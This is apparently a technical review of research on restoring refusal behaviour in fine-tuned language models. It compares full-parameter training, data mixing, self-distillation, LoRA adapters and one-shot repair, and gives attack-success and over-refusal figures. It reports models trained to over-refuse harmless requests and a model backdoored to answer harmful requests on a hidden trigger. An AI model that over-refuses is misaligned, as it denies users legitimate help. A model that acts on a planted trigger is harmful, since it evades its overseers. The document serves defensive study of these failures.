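Full-parameter training can change any weight, including those the model needs for its task. Researchers call the resulting loss of reasoning or other ability the safety tax. Huang and colleagues measured it on three reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. They describe all three as fine-tuned versions of the same Qwen instruct model. These models are a good test for repair because fine-tuning them to reason had made them less safe. The Qwen model gave harmful answers to 16.7%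 of test questions, compared with 29.5% to 60.4% for the reasoning models.

The researchers trained every weight of each model on one of two datasets of 1,000 examples each. DirectRefusal pairs harmful requests with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and a refusal. SafeChain contains long reasoning that another model wrote. The table shows each model's accuracy on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and the share of 1,000 harmful questions that it answered harmfully.

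| Model | GPQA: before | After DirectRefusal | After SafeChain | Harmful answers: before | After DirectRefusal | After SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 58.6% | 35.4% | 51.5% | 60.4% | 0.8% | 30.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 55.6% | 40.4% | 54.5% | 50.7% | 6.3% | 42.1% |
| LIMO-32B | 49.5% | 34.8% | 41.4% | 29.5% | 1.2% | 30.5% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it also erased all the gains the models had made on GPQA by learning to reason, leaving them no better than the original Qwen model, which scored 40.4%. The accuracy of s1.1-32B on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, fell from 91.6% to 48.8%. SafeChain harmed reasoning less but also restored less safety. With SafeChain, LIMO-32B lost 8 points on GPQA and became no safer.

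These losses are probably larger than a careful owner would see. The training data contained no general examples, and DirectRefusal's fixed thinking may have taught the models to stop reasoning early. The learning rate was also 50 times the rate another team chose for full-parameter safety training after finding that high rates made models forget their skills. *Safety Tax* shows that simple re-training can badly damage a model, but the size of the loss depends on the owner's choices.

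Safety re-training can make a model refuse harmless requests, as well as weaken its reasoning. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, trained the 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1 on DirectRefusal. The model refused none of the harmless requests in XSTest before this training and half of them afterwards. With R1-ACT, a dataset that teaches the model to assess whether a request is harmful before deciding how to respond, the share was 19%.

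### Mixing in general examples

The usual way to protect general ability is to train on general examples alongside the safety data. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this by training all the weights of two instruct models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They mixed 4,000 safety examples from SafeEdit with 4,000 to 20,000 general examples, in steps of 4,000, from OpenOrca, a collection of answers by GPT-4. More general data preserved more general ability but reduced the gain in safety, and none of the ratios tested avoided this trade-off.

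They also compared three sources of general data. LIMA, a small set of carefully chosen examples, gave the largest gain in safety and the largest loss of ability, while OpenOrca gave the smallest loss. These differences could be due to the amount of data rather than its quality, because LIMA supplied only about 1,000 examples and OpenOrca supplied 10,000.

The table gives their scores before supervised refusal training, after training on safety examples alone, and after training on safety examples plus 12,000 general examples. Each cell lists the three scores in that order. WildJailbreak is a collection of harmful requests disguised to get past refusals. MT-Bench scores conversation from 1 to 10.

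| Model | Attack success rate, WildJailbreak | MATH-500 accuracy | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.1% → 0.1% → 16.3% | 71.2% → 60.4% → 61.4% | 7.65 → 6.64 → 6.80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.3% → 0.1% → 15.3% | 45.8% → 32.6% → 42.0% | 7.43 → 6.06 → 7.10 |
| Mistral-7B | 56.7% → 0.0% → 29.4% | 10.0% → 0.4% → 14.4% | 6.55 → 3.08 → 5.83 |

Mixing in general examples preserved most of the Llama and Mistral models' abilities but did little for Qwen, which still lost almost 10 points in mathematics. It also removed much of the protection against WildJailbreak. On two other collections of attacks, the mixture still lowered the attack success rate to between 2% and 5%, so the loss of safety depends heavily on the test.

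The largest loss was in Llama's MMLU score, which fell from 54.5% to 9.3% after training on safety examples alone. That is well below what guessing would earn, so forgetting alone can't explain it. Mou and colleagues found that models trained this way often refused harmless requests, and they counted a reply as correct only if it began with the right letter. The model may therefore have kept much of its knowledge despite failing the test.

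DPO changed the models less. With general examples mixed in, it lowered Qwen's mathematics score by only 2 points but left its ASR on WildJailbreak at 30.0%. For Llama, the rate rose slightly, from 18.3% to 21.2%. An owner who chooses DPO to protect a model's skills should therefore check whether it has restored any safety.

All these experiments started from intact instruct models and tried to make them more resistant to attack. Restoring plain refusals in a fine-tuned model may take less training and so do less damage. Still, the experiments show that an owner who chooses full-parameter training has to look for a suitable mixture of safety and general data. Mou and colleagues found that a LoRA adapter mostly avoided the damage without any general data.

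### Reducing the loss

Several papers from 2026 examine whether the training text causes the safety tax. Xie and colleagues suspected that models lose reasoning ability because they have to imitate another model's style. They asked s1.1-7B to restate each piece of safety reasoning and each reply in its own words, and kept the original wherever the new version was too long or commented on the instructions. They then trained all the weights on the resulting text.

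With the original DirectRefusal data, the model's average score on four reasoning tests fell from 57.8% to 18.5%. With the rewritten data, it fell only to 48.7%, and the share of safe replies was 96.3%, compared with 99.5% for the original data. Rewriting raised the reasoning score by 21 points for R1-ACT but only 3 for STAR-1, whose original version had done less damage. On the 32-billion-parameter model, rewriting DirectRefusal reduced the loss in reasoning score from 21 points to 8.

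Rewriting requires few extra resources because the owner already has the model, but the exact gains are uncertain. With 600 examples and no rewriting, accuracy on mathematics was 16.4% in one of the paper's experiments and 29.0% in another, though both appear to use the same setting.

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, go further and train without replies written in advance. Their method, OPSA, uses two copies of the model. The student is trained, and it receives only the request and writes an answer. The teacher stays frozen and is also told either that the request is harmful and it must refuse, or that it is harmless and it must help. At each token of the student's answer, training moves the student's probabilities for the next token towards the teacher's. Training changes almost nothing where the two already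 agree, so it concentrates on the few words that determine whether the student refuses or complies.

Fu and colleagues trained all the weights of five reasoning models on 40,000 requests, using four A100 GPUs for each of the larger models. The table shows averages over three tests of harmful requests, five of reasoning and coding, and two of over-refusal. Before training, every model refused fewer than 2% of the harmless requests.

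| Model | Harmful answers, before → after | Reasoning and coding, before → after | Over-refusal, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.9% → 15.4% | 51.7% → 48.0% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 49.2% → 3.9% | 71.4% → 72.0% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.3% → 1.9% | 84.0% → 86.6% | 6.2% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 73.3% → 32.3% | 61.2% → 60.9% | 6.3% |
| R1-Distill-8B | 54.8% → 8.8% | 73.0% → 71.8% | 4.1% |

This is the best evidence that full-parameter safety training does not have to ruin a model. A comparison method, ThinkSafe, also used the model's own safe replies but trained on them with ordinary supervised learning. On average, OPSA scored 3 points higher than ThinkSafe on reasoning and coding and 4 points higher on a combined measure of safety and over-refusal. The apparent gain for Qwen3-8B came entirely from coding, while its scores in mathematics and science fell by up to 2 points.

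After the training, Qwen3-1.7B refused 21% of the harmless requests in one collection, up from none. The training also didn't stop determined attackers. When the researchers tried many human-written attack templates on Qwen3-8B, at least one template succeeded for 62% of the harmful behaviours tested, down from 100% before training.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, reduce the loss within reinforcement learning. They train on safety and reasoning problems together and calculate a separate gradient, or direction of change, for each. When the safety gradient *gₛ* would make reasoning worse, they remove the part of it that points against the reasoning gradient *gᵣ*:

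corrected gₛ = gₛ − (gₛ · gᵣ / |gᵣ|²) gᵣ, whenever gₛ · gᵣ < 0

If the step is small enough, the corrected safety update cannot make the model worse on the reasoning problems used to calculate the gradient, but this is not guaranteed for larger steps or other kinds of problem. In tests on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, the average safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8, while average general ability fell from 65.5% to 64.8%. But the model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 39.8% to 33.7%, so the paper's claim to have effectively eliminated the safety tax is too strong. The correction itself added 2.5 points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming.

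The bigger damage was over-refusal. The version with those safety scores refused 47.7% of the harmless requests in three over-refusal tests, up from 4.7% before training. Adding harmless but alarming-looking requests to the training data cut this to 22.3%, but the safety score on two of the tests fell by 3 points. Refusing one such request in five would still be a serious fault in most products.

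### What re-training can add

Many cheap repairs restore something from the original instruct model, so at best they bring back its behaviour. Re-training with new data can teach a different policy. A developer that wants partial, safe answers where the old model refused outright, as OpenAI did for GPT-5, needs examples of those answers or rewards for giving them. A lender whose original model already discriminated on protected attributes likewise needs examples of non-discriminatory decisions or rewards for making them.

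A reasoning model can refuse in its final answer after writing out harmful details in its thinking, or without ever recognising the danger. Sun and colleagues tested whether the thinking itself was safe, and training raised their 7-billion-parameter model's score from 24.6% to 77.9%. They also trained DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, on 15,000 examples using 1,024 chips. Its score on the same test rose from 38.0% to 73.0%, and its MMLU score fell by 1.3 points.

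Re-training can teach a model something new without changing every weight. Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA learns as well as full-parameter training until the data contain more information than the adapter can hold. The 16,000 examples in the earlier calculation contain 8 million tokens, or at most 8 million bits at the lab's estimate of about one bit per token. A rank-16 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model has over 40 million parameters. At about 2 bits per parameter, it could store roughly ten times that much information. For most owners, the advantage of re-training over an edit to the weights therefore comes from the new examples rather than the number of weights that can change.

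Some forms of re-training also depend on safety the model already has. OPSA uses the damaged model itself as the teacher, so the method can only work if that model still refuses when told to. Fu and colleagues measure this with the flip rate, the share of harmful requests for which an added instruction turns an unsafe reply into a safe one. Their strongest instruction had a flip rate of 77.5% for Qwen3-0.6B and 54.3% for R1-Distill-1.5B, and in all three models they checked, instructions with higher flip rates produced safer models after training. An owner can measure the flip rate without any training. If the model keeps complying even when told that a request is harmful and that it must refuse, the owner will probably need safe replies from another source.

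## Safety training through a low-rank adapter

If the new examples matter more than the number of trainable weights, the owner can use the same examples to train far fewer weights. The owner freezes the fine-tuned model, attaches a LoRA adapter, and trains only the adapter on harmful requests paired with safe replies. This takes less computing and much less memory than full re-training, but its main advantage is that it may damage the model less. Two studies found that an adapter could make models much safer with little loss of their other abilities, even with no general examples in the training data. Their results differ on which models this works for.

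### The procedure

1. Load the fine-tuned model and freeze its weights. If the fine-tuning itself produced an adapter, merge that adapter first, so that the safety training acts on the model that users will get.
2. Attach a new adapter.
3. Train the adapter on harmful requests paired with safe replies, with the same loss as in supervised refusal training.
4. Save a checkpoint (a copy of the adapter) after each pass through the data, and test every checkpoint for safety, over-refusal and task performance.
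5. Choose one checkpoint, then merge it into the weights or keep it as a separate file.

The learning rate is the easiest setting to get wrong. Thinking Machines Lab tried many rates on 14 Llama and Qwen models and found that the best rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full-parameter training. For runs of under 100 steps or so, the ratio may be closer to fifteen. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer* warns that people often keep the same learning rate when they switch from full-parameter training to LoRA. Learning rates for published safety adapters vary a lot. Mou and colleagues used 10⁻⁵, while *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) used 10⁻⁴, at rank 8 and for three or four passes over the data.

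The owner must also decide where to put the adapter. Each layer of a language model has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP block, which transforms each token's activations separately. Thinking Machines Lab found that adapters on the attention blocks alone learned less well than adapters on the MLP blocks, even with the same number of parameters. Adapting both was no better than adapting the MLP blocks alone.

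More training passes strengthen the model's refusals but also give it more time to forget other things. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) found that a small language model trained with adapters kept forgetting after its accuracy on the new task had stopped improving. The owner should therefore save every checkpoint. Suppose three checkpoints have attack success rates of 12%, 5% and 4%, and task accuracies of 81%, 80% and 74%. None beats another on both measures, so all three are on the Pareto frontier. An owner who will accept a loss of at most two points from an original task accuracy of 82% would choose the second. The final test should use new prompts, because the best score among several checkpoints will be partly due to luck.

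A separate adapter is easier to remove than a merged one if users complain of needless refusals. One server can also hold many separate adapters in memory and use them at the same time, which suits a provider with many customers. But anyone who has the files can leave a separate adapter out, so an owner who publishes the model should merge the adapter into the model's weights.

### Results on instruction-tuned models

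Mou and colleagues trained four instruct models on the same 4,000 SafeEdit examples, once by updating all the weights and once by training only a low-rank adapter (LoRA), usually of rank 8. Each cell lists the scores before training, after full-parameter training and after LoRA training.

| Model | Attack success rate, WildJailbreak | MATH-500 accuracy | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.1% → 0.1% → 7.8% | 71.2% → 60.4% → 70.2% | 70.4% → 67.2% → 69.5% |
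| Qwen2.5-14B | 29.6% → 0.1% → 6.1% | 74.8% → 59.4% → 71.0% | 75.5% → 45.2% → 73.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.3% → 0.1% → 0.5% | 45.8% → 32.6% → 45.6% | 54.5% → 9.3% → 53.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 56.7% → 0.0% → 7.2% | 10.0% → 0.4% → 12.6% | 56.8% → 6.3% → 53.4% |

Full-parameter training stopped more of the attacks, but the adapter stopped most of them and did far less damage. After adapter training, Qwen2.5-7B solved five fewer of the 500 mathematics problems, a drop of one point that is well within the margin of error of about four points. After full-parameter training, it solved 54 fewer. The adapter also did better on both safety and mathematics than full-parameter training with 12,000 general examples mixed in. An owner who uses an adapter may therefore not need to search for the right mixture of data.

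The difference is largest in Llama's MMLU score. Refusals and badly formatted answers probably caused part of the score's sharp drop under full-parameter training, so the adapter's advantage may come partly from preserving the way the model answers. In one example from the paper, Llama with full-parameter DPO training answered a multiple-choice question wrongly and ignored the required format. With a refusal-trained adapter instead, it answered correctly and followed the format.

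The adapter lowered Mistral's MMLU score by 3.4 points and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's mathematics score by 3.8. Mou and colleagues report no over-refusal scores.

Combining LoRA with DPO preserved ability even better but restored less safety. On WildJailbreak, the attack success rate fell only from 40.1% to 29.4% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 56.7% to 40.0% for Mistral. No general score fell by more than two points in any of the four models. DPO changed the weights much less than refusal training did, which probably explains both results. Full-parameter DPO ran for one pass and full-parameter refusal training for three, so the amount of training may explain some of the gap between the two methods.

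Owners may need to repair a model more than once, because attackers keep finding new ways to get past its refusals. To simulate this, Mou and colleagues divided the 15 types of attack in SafeEdit into three groups and trained on them in three rounds.

| Model | Attack success rate, WildJailbreak, before and after each round | All examples at once |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.1% → 32.6% → 21.7% → 14.6% | 7.8% |
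| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.3% → 10.8% → 5.8% → 1.5% | 0.5% |

After three rounds, both models were within about one point of their original mathematics and MMLU scores, but they were less safe than after a single round with all the examples. Full-parameter DPO, the comparison method, reduced Llama's MMLU score from 54.5% to 44.7%. The two methods differ in both the training objective and the number of trainable weights, so the comparison can't show how much the adapter contributed.

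Shuttleworth and colleagues give a reason for caution about repeated patches. They trained a small model, RoBERTa, on six different tasks in turn, merging each adapter into the model before starting the next. The model lost its earlier skills faster with LoRA than with full-parameter training, and fastest at the lowest ranks. Three rounds of training on similar refusals are a milder test than six different tasks. Still, an owner with new attack examples can avoid the risk with little compute by discarding the old adapter and training a new one on all the examples collected so far.

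### Results on reasoning models

Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested whether an adapter could avoid the safety tax in three DeepSeek reasoning models built on Qwen and Llama, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They trained the models on DirectRefusal, for five passes with full-parameter training and for ten with a rank-1 adapter on only the MLP blocks. They tested every checkpoint on harmful requests, competition mathematics (AIME), science (GPQA) and programming.

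At its better checkpoints, the adapter made each model about as safe as full-parameter training did and kept the model's reasoning close to its original level. The 8-billion-parameter model became slightly worse at mathematics, and the largest model became slightly worse at programming.

In further tests on the largest model, rank 1 gave the best combination of safety and mathematics of the ranks tried, and nearly the best for science. The mathematics test, AIME, has only 30 problems, though, so small differences between ranks may be chance. An adapter on only the up-projections, the matrices that expand the activation vector in each MLP block, generally did as well as one on the whole block, and did better in programming. An adapter on the down-projections, which shrink the vector again, did worse. The middle layers mattered most, and adapters in layers 17 to 32 of the model's 48 worked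 nearly as well as adapters in every layer. A rank-1 adapter on those 16 up-projections has about 300,000 parameters, or 0.002% of the model.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman's comparison of LoRA with full-parameter training is less fair than the one by Mou and colleagues, who gave LoRA ten times the learning rate of full-parameter training. Xue and Mirzasoleiman used 5 × 10⁻⁵ for both, which is 50 times the rate that Mou and colleagues chose for full-parameter training. They also chose from ten LoRA checkpoints but only five full-parameter ones. *Learning Rate Matters* describes a similar problem with improved versions of LoRA, whose reported gains often rest on fixed or narrowly tuned settings. LoRA's advantage is probably real, because it also appears in the fairer comparison, but Xue and Mirzasoleiman's experiment probably overstates it. Neither study compared an adapter with full-parameter training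 on safety data rewritten in the model's own style, which Xie and colleagues found much less damaging than the original text.

### Over-refusal and the choice of examples

Xue and Mirzasoleiman did not measure over-refusal either. They mention that the fully trained models often refused to answer programming questions, so some of the apparent loss in reasoning may be refusal of harmless requests. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) measured over-refusal in *ThinkSafe*. They trained several models, including two of Xue and Mirzasoleiman's three, with the same kind of adapter but different safety data. The adapter had rank 32 and acted on two of the attention matrices. The table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama reasoning model.

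| Training data | Harmful answers, HarmBench | Harmful answers, StrongREJECT | Over-refusal, XSTest | Reasoning, average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3% | 54.0% | 0.4% | 67.7% |
| DirectRefusal | 32.4% | 0.6% | 50.0% | 62.9% |
| STAR-1 | 21.3% | 3.5% | 12.0% | 64.5% |
| ThinkSafe | 27.1% | 26.5% | 1.6% | 67.6% |

After training on DirectRefusal, the model refused almost everything on StrongREJECT, the safety test in Xue and Mirzasoleiman's main results, but it also refused half of the harmless requests. In two larger Qwen3 models, training on the same data left average reasoning performance intact but raised over-refusal from under 1% to between 32% and 38%. The adapter limited the damage to reasoning, but the model couldn't learn which requests to refuse from training data that contained only refusals.

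ThinkSafe avoids this with different examples. The researchers tell the original model that a request is harmful and that it should refuse, then collect the reasoning and refusals it writes. They also collect its ordinary answers to harmless requests. Llama Guard 3 removes anything it classifies as unsafe, and the researchers train the adapter on the rest for three passes. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, harmful answers on HarmBench fell from 35.1% to 9.1%, over-refusal rose only from 0.4% to 1.2%, and the average reasoning score rose from 76.1% to 78.4%. But Llama Guard 3 also judged the results on harmful requests, so the model may partly have learned to produce answers that Llama Guard 3 classifies as safe.

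The wording of the examples may matter more for adapters than for full-parameter training. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) trained models to label prompts as safe or unsafe, and found that LoRA caught up with full-parameter training once each label came with a reason. LoRA kept 60% of the gain even when the reasons came from other prompts with the same label. This is only weak evidence about safety repair, because labelling a request is a different task from answering it safely.

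Training only an adapter can also weaken a model's reasoning. Li, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, trained the same Llama reasoning model on SafeChain through a rank-16 adapter on every linear layer, with extra reasoning examples to protect its skills. Its score on school mathematics fell from 88% to 63%. When Lee and colleagues trained the model on SafeChain through their narrower adapter, the score fell only from 87.7% to 86.1%. The broader adapter or some other difference in the training could explain the gap. An owner who trains only an adapter should still test every checkpoint's abilities.

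### Why an adapter might spare other abilities

Mou and colleagues attribute LoRA's advantage to the directions in which it changes the weights. An adapter changes a layer's output for an input *x* by an amount proportional to *BAx*. If *x* is orthogonal to every row of *A*, then *Ax* = 0 and the layer's output stays the same.

Suppose a layer has three inputs and an adapter's *A* is the single row (0, 0, 1). For a mathematics problem with activations (3, 1, 0), *Ax* is 0, so the adapter leaves the output unchanged. For a harmful request with activations (1, 1, 2), *Ax* is 2, so the adapter changes the output. An adapter trained to respond to such a direction could add refusal without affecting mathematics.

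To test this, the researchers compared the eight input directions to which each original matrix responds most strongly with the eight to which the change from training responds most strongly. They used cosine similarity, which is 0 for directions at right angles and 1 for identical ones. The largest similarity was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full-parameter training. Adapters trained on finance or programming examples overlapped more with the original matrix than the safety adapter did, and they harmed general ability more. Although the safety adapter changed the weights more than full-parameter training did in most layers, it shifted the model's activations less on harmless requests and more on attacks.

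The activation measurements support the explanation better than the overlap figures do. A matrix with 4,096 inputs can respond to 4,096 independent directions, but the comparison covers only eight. If both sets of eight were random, the largest similarity between them would be about 0.04. A value below 0.1 is therefore close to what chance would produce, and doesn't show that the adapter encodes safety separately.

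Other experiments also count against the explanation. Xue and Mirzasoleiman removed the part of a trained adapter that overlapped with the 64 strongest directions of each original matrix. This made the model less safe until they strengthened the rest of the adapter. After that, removing the overlap slightly improved results on three reasoning tests and slightly worsened them on another. If overlap were the main cause of the damage, removing it should have helped more consistently. Ponkshe and colleagues' doubts that safety has a separate place in the weights also apply here.

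Shuttleworth and colleagues found that LoRA often adds strong output directions nearly at right angles to those in the original matrix, and that these can cause forgetting. When they weakened the strongest of these directions in one model trained on mathematics, the model recovered a third of what it had forgotten and lost only 0.1% of its accuracy on the new task. This need not contradict the overlap figures, which concern input directions, but it does mean that an adapter whose directions differ from the model's own is not necessarily harmless.

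### The cost of too much rank

Xue and Mirzasoleiman offer a different explanation, which they prove for a simplified linear model. They assume that the existing ability and the new safety task use separate input directions, and that training continues until the error on the safety task reaches its minimum.

Suppose that refusal needs one direction and the ability uses several of equal strength. The safety examples contain faint noise along the ability's directions, and training reduces the model's error by removing its response to that noise. Full-parameter training does this in all of the ability's directions, which erases the ability completely. A rank-1 adapter can learn only refusal, so the ability survives. A rank-3 adapter learns refusal and also erases two of the ability's directions. An ability spread over four directions would lose half its strength, but one spread over 100 would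 lose only 2%.

In general, if *r* is the adapter's rank and *r₀* is the rank that refusal needs, and the noise is weak, then

share of the ability lost ≤ (r − r₀) / d, where d = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

Here σ₁, σ₂, … are the strengths of the ability's directions, from strongest to weakest. When they are equal, *d* is the number of directions. If the strengths are 3, 1, 1 and 1, then *d* is 12/9, or 1.33, and a single spare direction can destroy 75% of the ability. An adapter should therefore do least harm when the new behaviour is simple and the ability depends on many directions of similar strength. Xue and Mirzasoleiman think that refusal is such a behaviour and reasoning such an ability.

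The theory fits their finding that rank 1 worked best, but it fits the results of Mou and colleagues less well. Rank made only a slight difference to Mou and colleagues' models, though very high ranks weakened the safety gain and very low ranks reduced general ability more. The 14-billion-parameter model did best at rank 16. Real training also usually stops long before the point the theory describes, and neither study measured how many directions reasoning uses. An owner should test several ranks, perhaps 1, 8 and 16.

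### Why the two studies disagree

The theory predicts that an adapter will protect a simple ability less well than a complex one. To check this, Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained an ordinary instruct model for safety and measured how well it still followed instructions. With this model, LoRA no longer offered a good balance between safety and ability. Mou and colleagues did find a good balance in all four of their instruct models, but their experiments differed from Xue and Mirzasoleiman's in almost every respect.

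| | Xue and Mirzasoleiman | Mou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct models | One, with 1.5 billion parameters | Four, with 7 to 14 billion |
| Safety test | StrongREJECT | Three collections of attacks |
| Ability tests | Short reading and inference questions | Conversation, knowledge, mathematics and programming |
| Learning rate, LoRA | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Learning rate, full-parameter | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ |

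The training data probably differed too. SafeEdit's safe replies vary with the request, while DirectRefusal, which Xue and Mirzasoleiman used in their main experiments, repeats one fixed thought.

The model's size is a likely cause of the failure. Lee and colleagues used adapters to train four Qwen3 reasoning models on DirectRefusal, so the size varied while the kind of ability stayed the same. The model with 0.6 billion parameters lost 4.3 points in reasoning and refused 84% of the harmless requests in XSTest. The one with 1.7 billion lost 0.9 points and refused 62%. The models with 4 and 8 billion lost almost nothing in reasoning. A failure in one model with 1.5 billion parameters is therefore weak evidence that adapters don't suit instruct models in general.

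The two results may also concern different abilities. Mathematics and programming are complex even in an instruct model, so under the theory they should survive, and they mostly did. For instruct models with 7 billion parameters or more, the direct tests by Mou and colleagues are a better guide than a prediction from one small model. Owners of smaller models should expect more damage and check for it carefully.

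### Models fine-tuned for a particular field

Neither study started with a typical customer's fine-tuned model. Mou and colleagues used intact instruct models. The other study used reasoning models with weak safety, but a developer had trained them at scale for general reasoning, which is very different from fine-tuning on a bank's correspondence.

Li and colleagues come closer. They repaired two public models that other people had fine-tuned, one for medicine and one for finance, using adapters but a different training objective. Their method, SafeReAct, needs harmful requests but no safe replies. It first makes a temporary safer copy of the fine-tuned model by removing weights that matter for the specialist task but not for general or safe answers. It then gives this copy harmful requests, each followed by a reminder not to produce harmful content, and records the activations. Finally,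 it trains the adapter to minimise

loss = a(1 − t/2T) × safety mismatch + a(t/2T) × task mismatch

where *t* is the current training step, *T* is the total number of steps and *a* is a constant. The safety mismatch is the distance between the model's activations on harmful requests and those of the safer copy. The task mismatch is the distance between its activations on task examples and those of the original fine-tuned model. Training begins with safety alone and ends with equal weight on both. With rank-16 adapters on every fifth layer, it took 300 steps on one A100.

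On JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests, the medical model's rate of harmful answers fell from 66% to 6%, and its score on medical exam questions fell from 77% to 74%. The finance model's rate of harmful answers fell from 47% to 3%. These large improvements suggest that a low-rank change can repair the kind of model that owners actually have.

The exact rates are less certain. The 95% interval for the medical model's 6% runs from 2.8% to 12.5%, and the researchers used JailbreakBench to choose how many weights to remove from the safer copy, at least for the reasoning models. They report no finance score, so the repair may have made the finance model worse at finance. They measured over-refusal only in the reasoning models, where it rose by at most two points. They didn't try ordinary refusal training through an adapter on either specialist model, so these results don't show whether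 that simpler procedure would have worked as well.

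## Repair with one to a few hundred examples

The adapters described so far learned from a thousand or more safety examples. If fine-tuning only suppresses refusal, a model should need far fewer, because the examples would only have to reactivate behaviour it already has. In several recent experiments, one to fifty examples were enough to make a model refuse harmful requests again. None of these experiments measured how often the repaired models refused harmless requests.

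### How Safety at One Shot chooses its example

Zhang and colleagues began with 256 harmful requests in 11 categories, none of which appear in their tests. Llama-2-7B-Chat, with its safety training intact, wrote a refusal to each request. An algorithm then searched these pairs of requests and refusals for the one that would best repair the fine-tuned model.

The search has two levels. At the lower level, the fine-tuned model trains on a candidate pair. At the upper level, the algorithm compares the result with two other models and prefers the pair that minimises

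D(original, repaired) on harmful requests + D(fine-tuned, repaired) on task examples

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two models' word probabilities differ and is 0 when they are identical. The first term favours a model that treats harmful requests as the original instruct model did, and the second favours one that does the task as the fine-tuned model does. The researchers use gradients to approximate the solution. Each repair takes only about a minute of GPU time, so an owner could also try all 256 pairs.

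The search found a question about how to bypass security checks, with the answer "Sorry, I can't help you. Please follow security guidelines." The researchers trained the fine-tuned model on this single pair for ten passes, which meant ten weight updates, at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. They used the same pair for different open models, so a model's owner could probably skip the search and start with this pair.

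### Results on four models

The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on the 330 harmful requests that Qi and colleagues used in 2023. Each model was first fine-tuned either on 100 harmful examples, on database queries or on summaries of conversations. GPT-4.1 was repaired with ten examples instead of one because OpenAI's fine-tuning service requires at least ten.

| Model | Original | Harmful examples: fine-tuned → repaired | Database queries: fine-tuned → repaired | Summaries: fine-tuned → repaired |
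|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 95.5% → 0.0% | 18.5% → 0.0% | 30.9% → 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.6% | 98.5% → 16.4% | 34.5% → 17.0% | 45.2% → 18.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1% | 98.8% → 10.0% | 27.0% → 9.7% | 33.9% → 10.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 96.4% → 0.0% | 12.4% → 0.0% | not reported |

The repair lowered task scores by at most 0.3 points. It also worked after more hostile training. In one test, the researchers taught Llama to answer harmful requests whenever a hidden trigger appeared. The ASR with the trigger fell from 92.7% to zero, even though the repair example did not contain the trigger.

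After the repair, Mistral still gave harmful answers to 54 of the 330 requests (16.4%), though this was better than its original 23.6%. The repair made each model about as safe as it had been before fine-tuning, or somewhat safer. An owner whose original model was never very safe will need more than one refusal example. Recovery may also be less reliable than the table suggests, since *TRACE* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found it much weaker in a July re-test.

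### What one refusal can teach

The chosen answer is about a dozen tokens long, or about a dozen bits of information at Thinking Machines Lab's estimate of one bit per token. That is far too little to describe which requests are harmful, so the model must already contain most of that information.

Tests with other examples support this. Zhang and colleagues took a Llama-2 model with an attack success rate of 95.2% and repaired it with a single refusal, testing one from each category separately. A refusal about illegal activity lowered the rate to 0.6%, and one about privacy lowered it to 1.2%. The least effective refusals, about malware and personal financial advice, left rates of 16.4% and 15.2%. Three refusals of vaguer requests, such as how to cause damage, each left a rate of at most 0.3%. Even the malware refusal stopped most harmful answers, including those on other subjects.

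In one example that worked, taken from another dataset, the user asks to hear something bad and the assistant replies that it doesn't understand the question, which is not a refusal. Training on this pair lowered Llama-3.1's ASR from 95.5% to zero and Mistral's from 98.5% to 19.6%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the meaning of the refusal matters more than its wording, but this result suggests that the meaning matters less than they think. A short, unhelpful reply to a vaguely bad request may be enough to make the model refuse again.

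The model can also pick up the example's style. When asked for help making a bomb, the original Llama-3.1 refused and explained the danger and the legal consequences. The repaired model refused in two short sentences, the second of which was "Please follow safety guidelines."

A single refusal example is unlikely to help with harms that the original model never learned to recognise. Developers commonly cover all 11 of the tested categories in safety training, so the results provide little evidence about unfamiliar harms. A different repair restored general refusals in Seth and colleagues' lending assistant but left it biased, and repair with a single example may have the same limitation.

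### The gradient explanation

Zhang and colleagues explain the repair through the gradient, the direction in which training on the example would change the weights. For each weight matrix, they split the gradient *G* into separate directions, ordered from strongest to weakest:

G = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term is a matrix of rank 1, and σ is its strength. The share of the gradient's energy in the strongest *k* directions is

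(σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

In four open models, the strongest 20 directions held between 86% and 95% of the energy. When the researchers changed the weights along only these 20 directions, without further training, the models became about as safe as they had been before fine-tuning. The models still gave many harmful answers when the change was smaller than 0.8 on the researchers' scale, and they began to refuse harmless requests when it was larger than 1.2.

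The energy figures are weaker evidence than they look. Each token in a training example adds one rank-1 term to the gradient of a weight matrix, so the gradient's rank can't exceed the number of tokens. Any short example would therefore give a low-rank gradient, whether or not it concerned safety.

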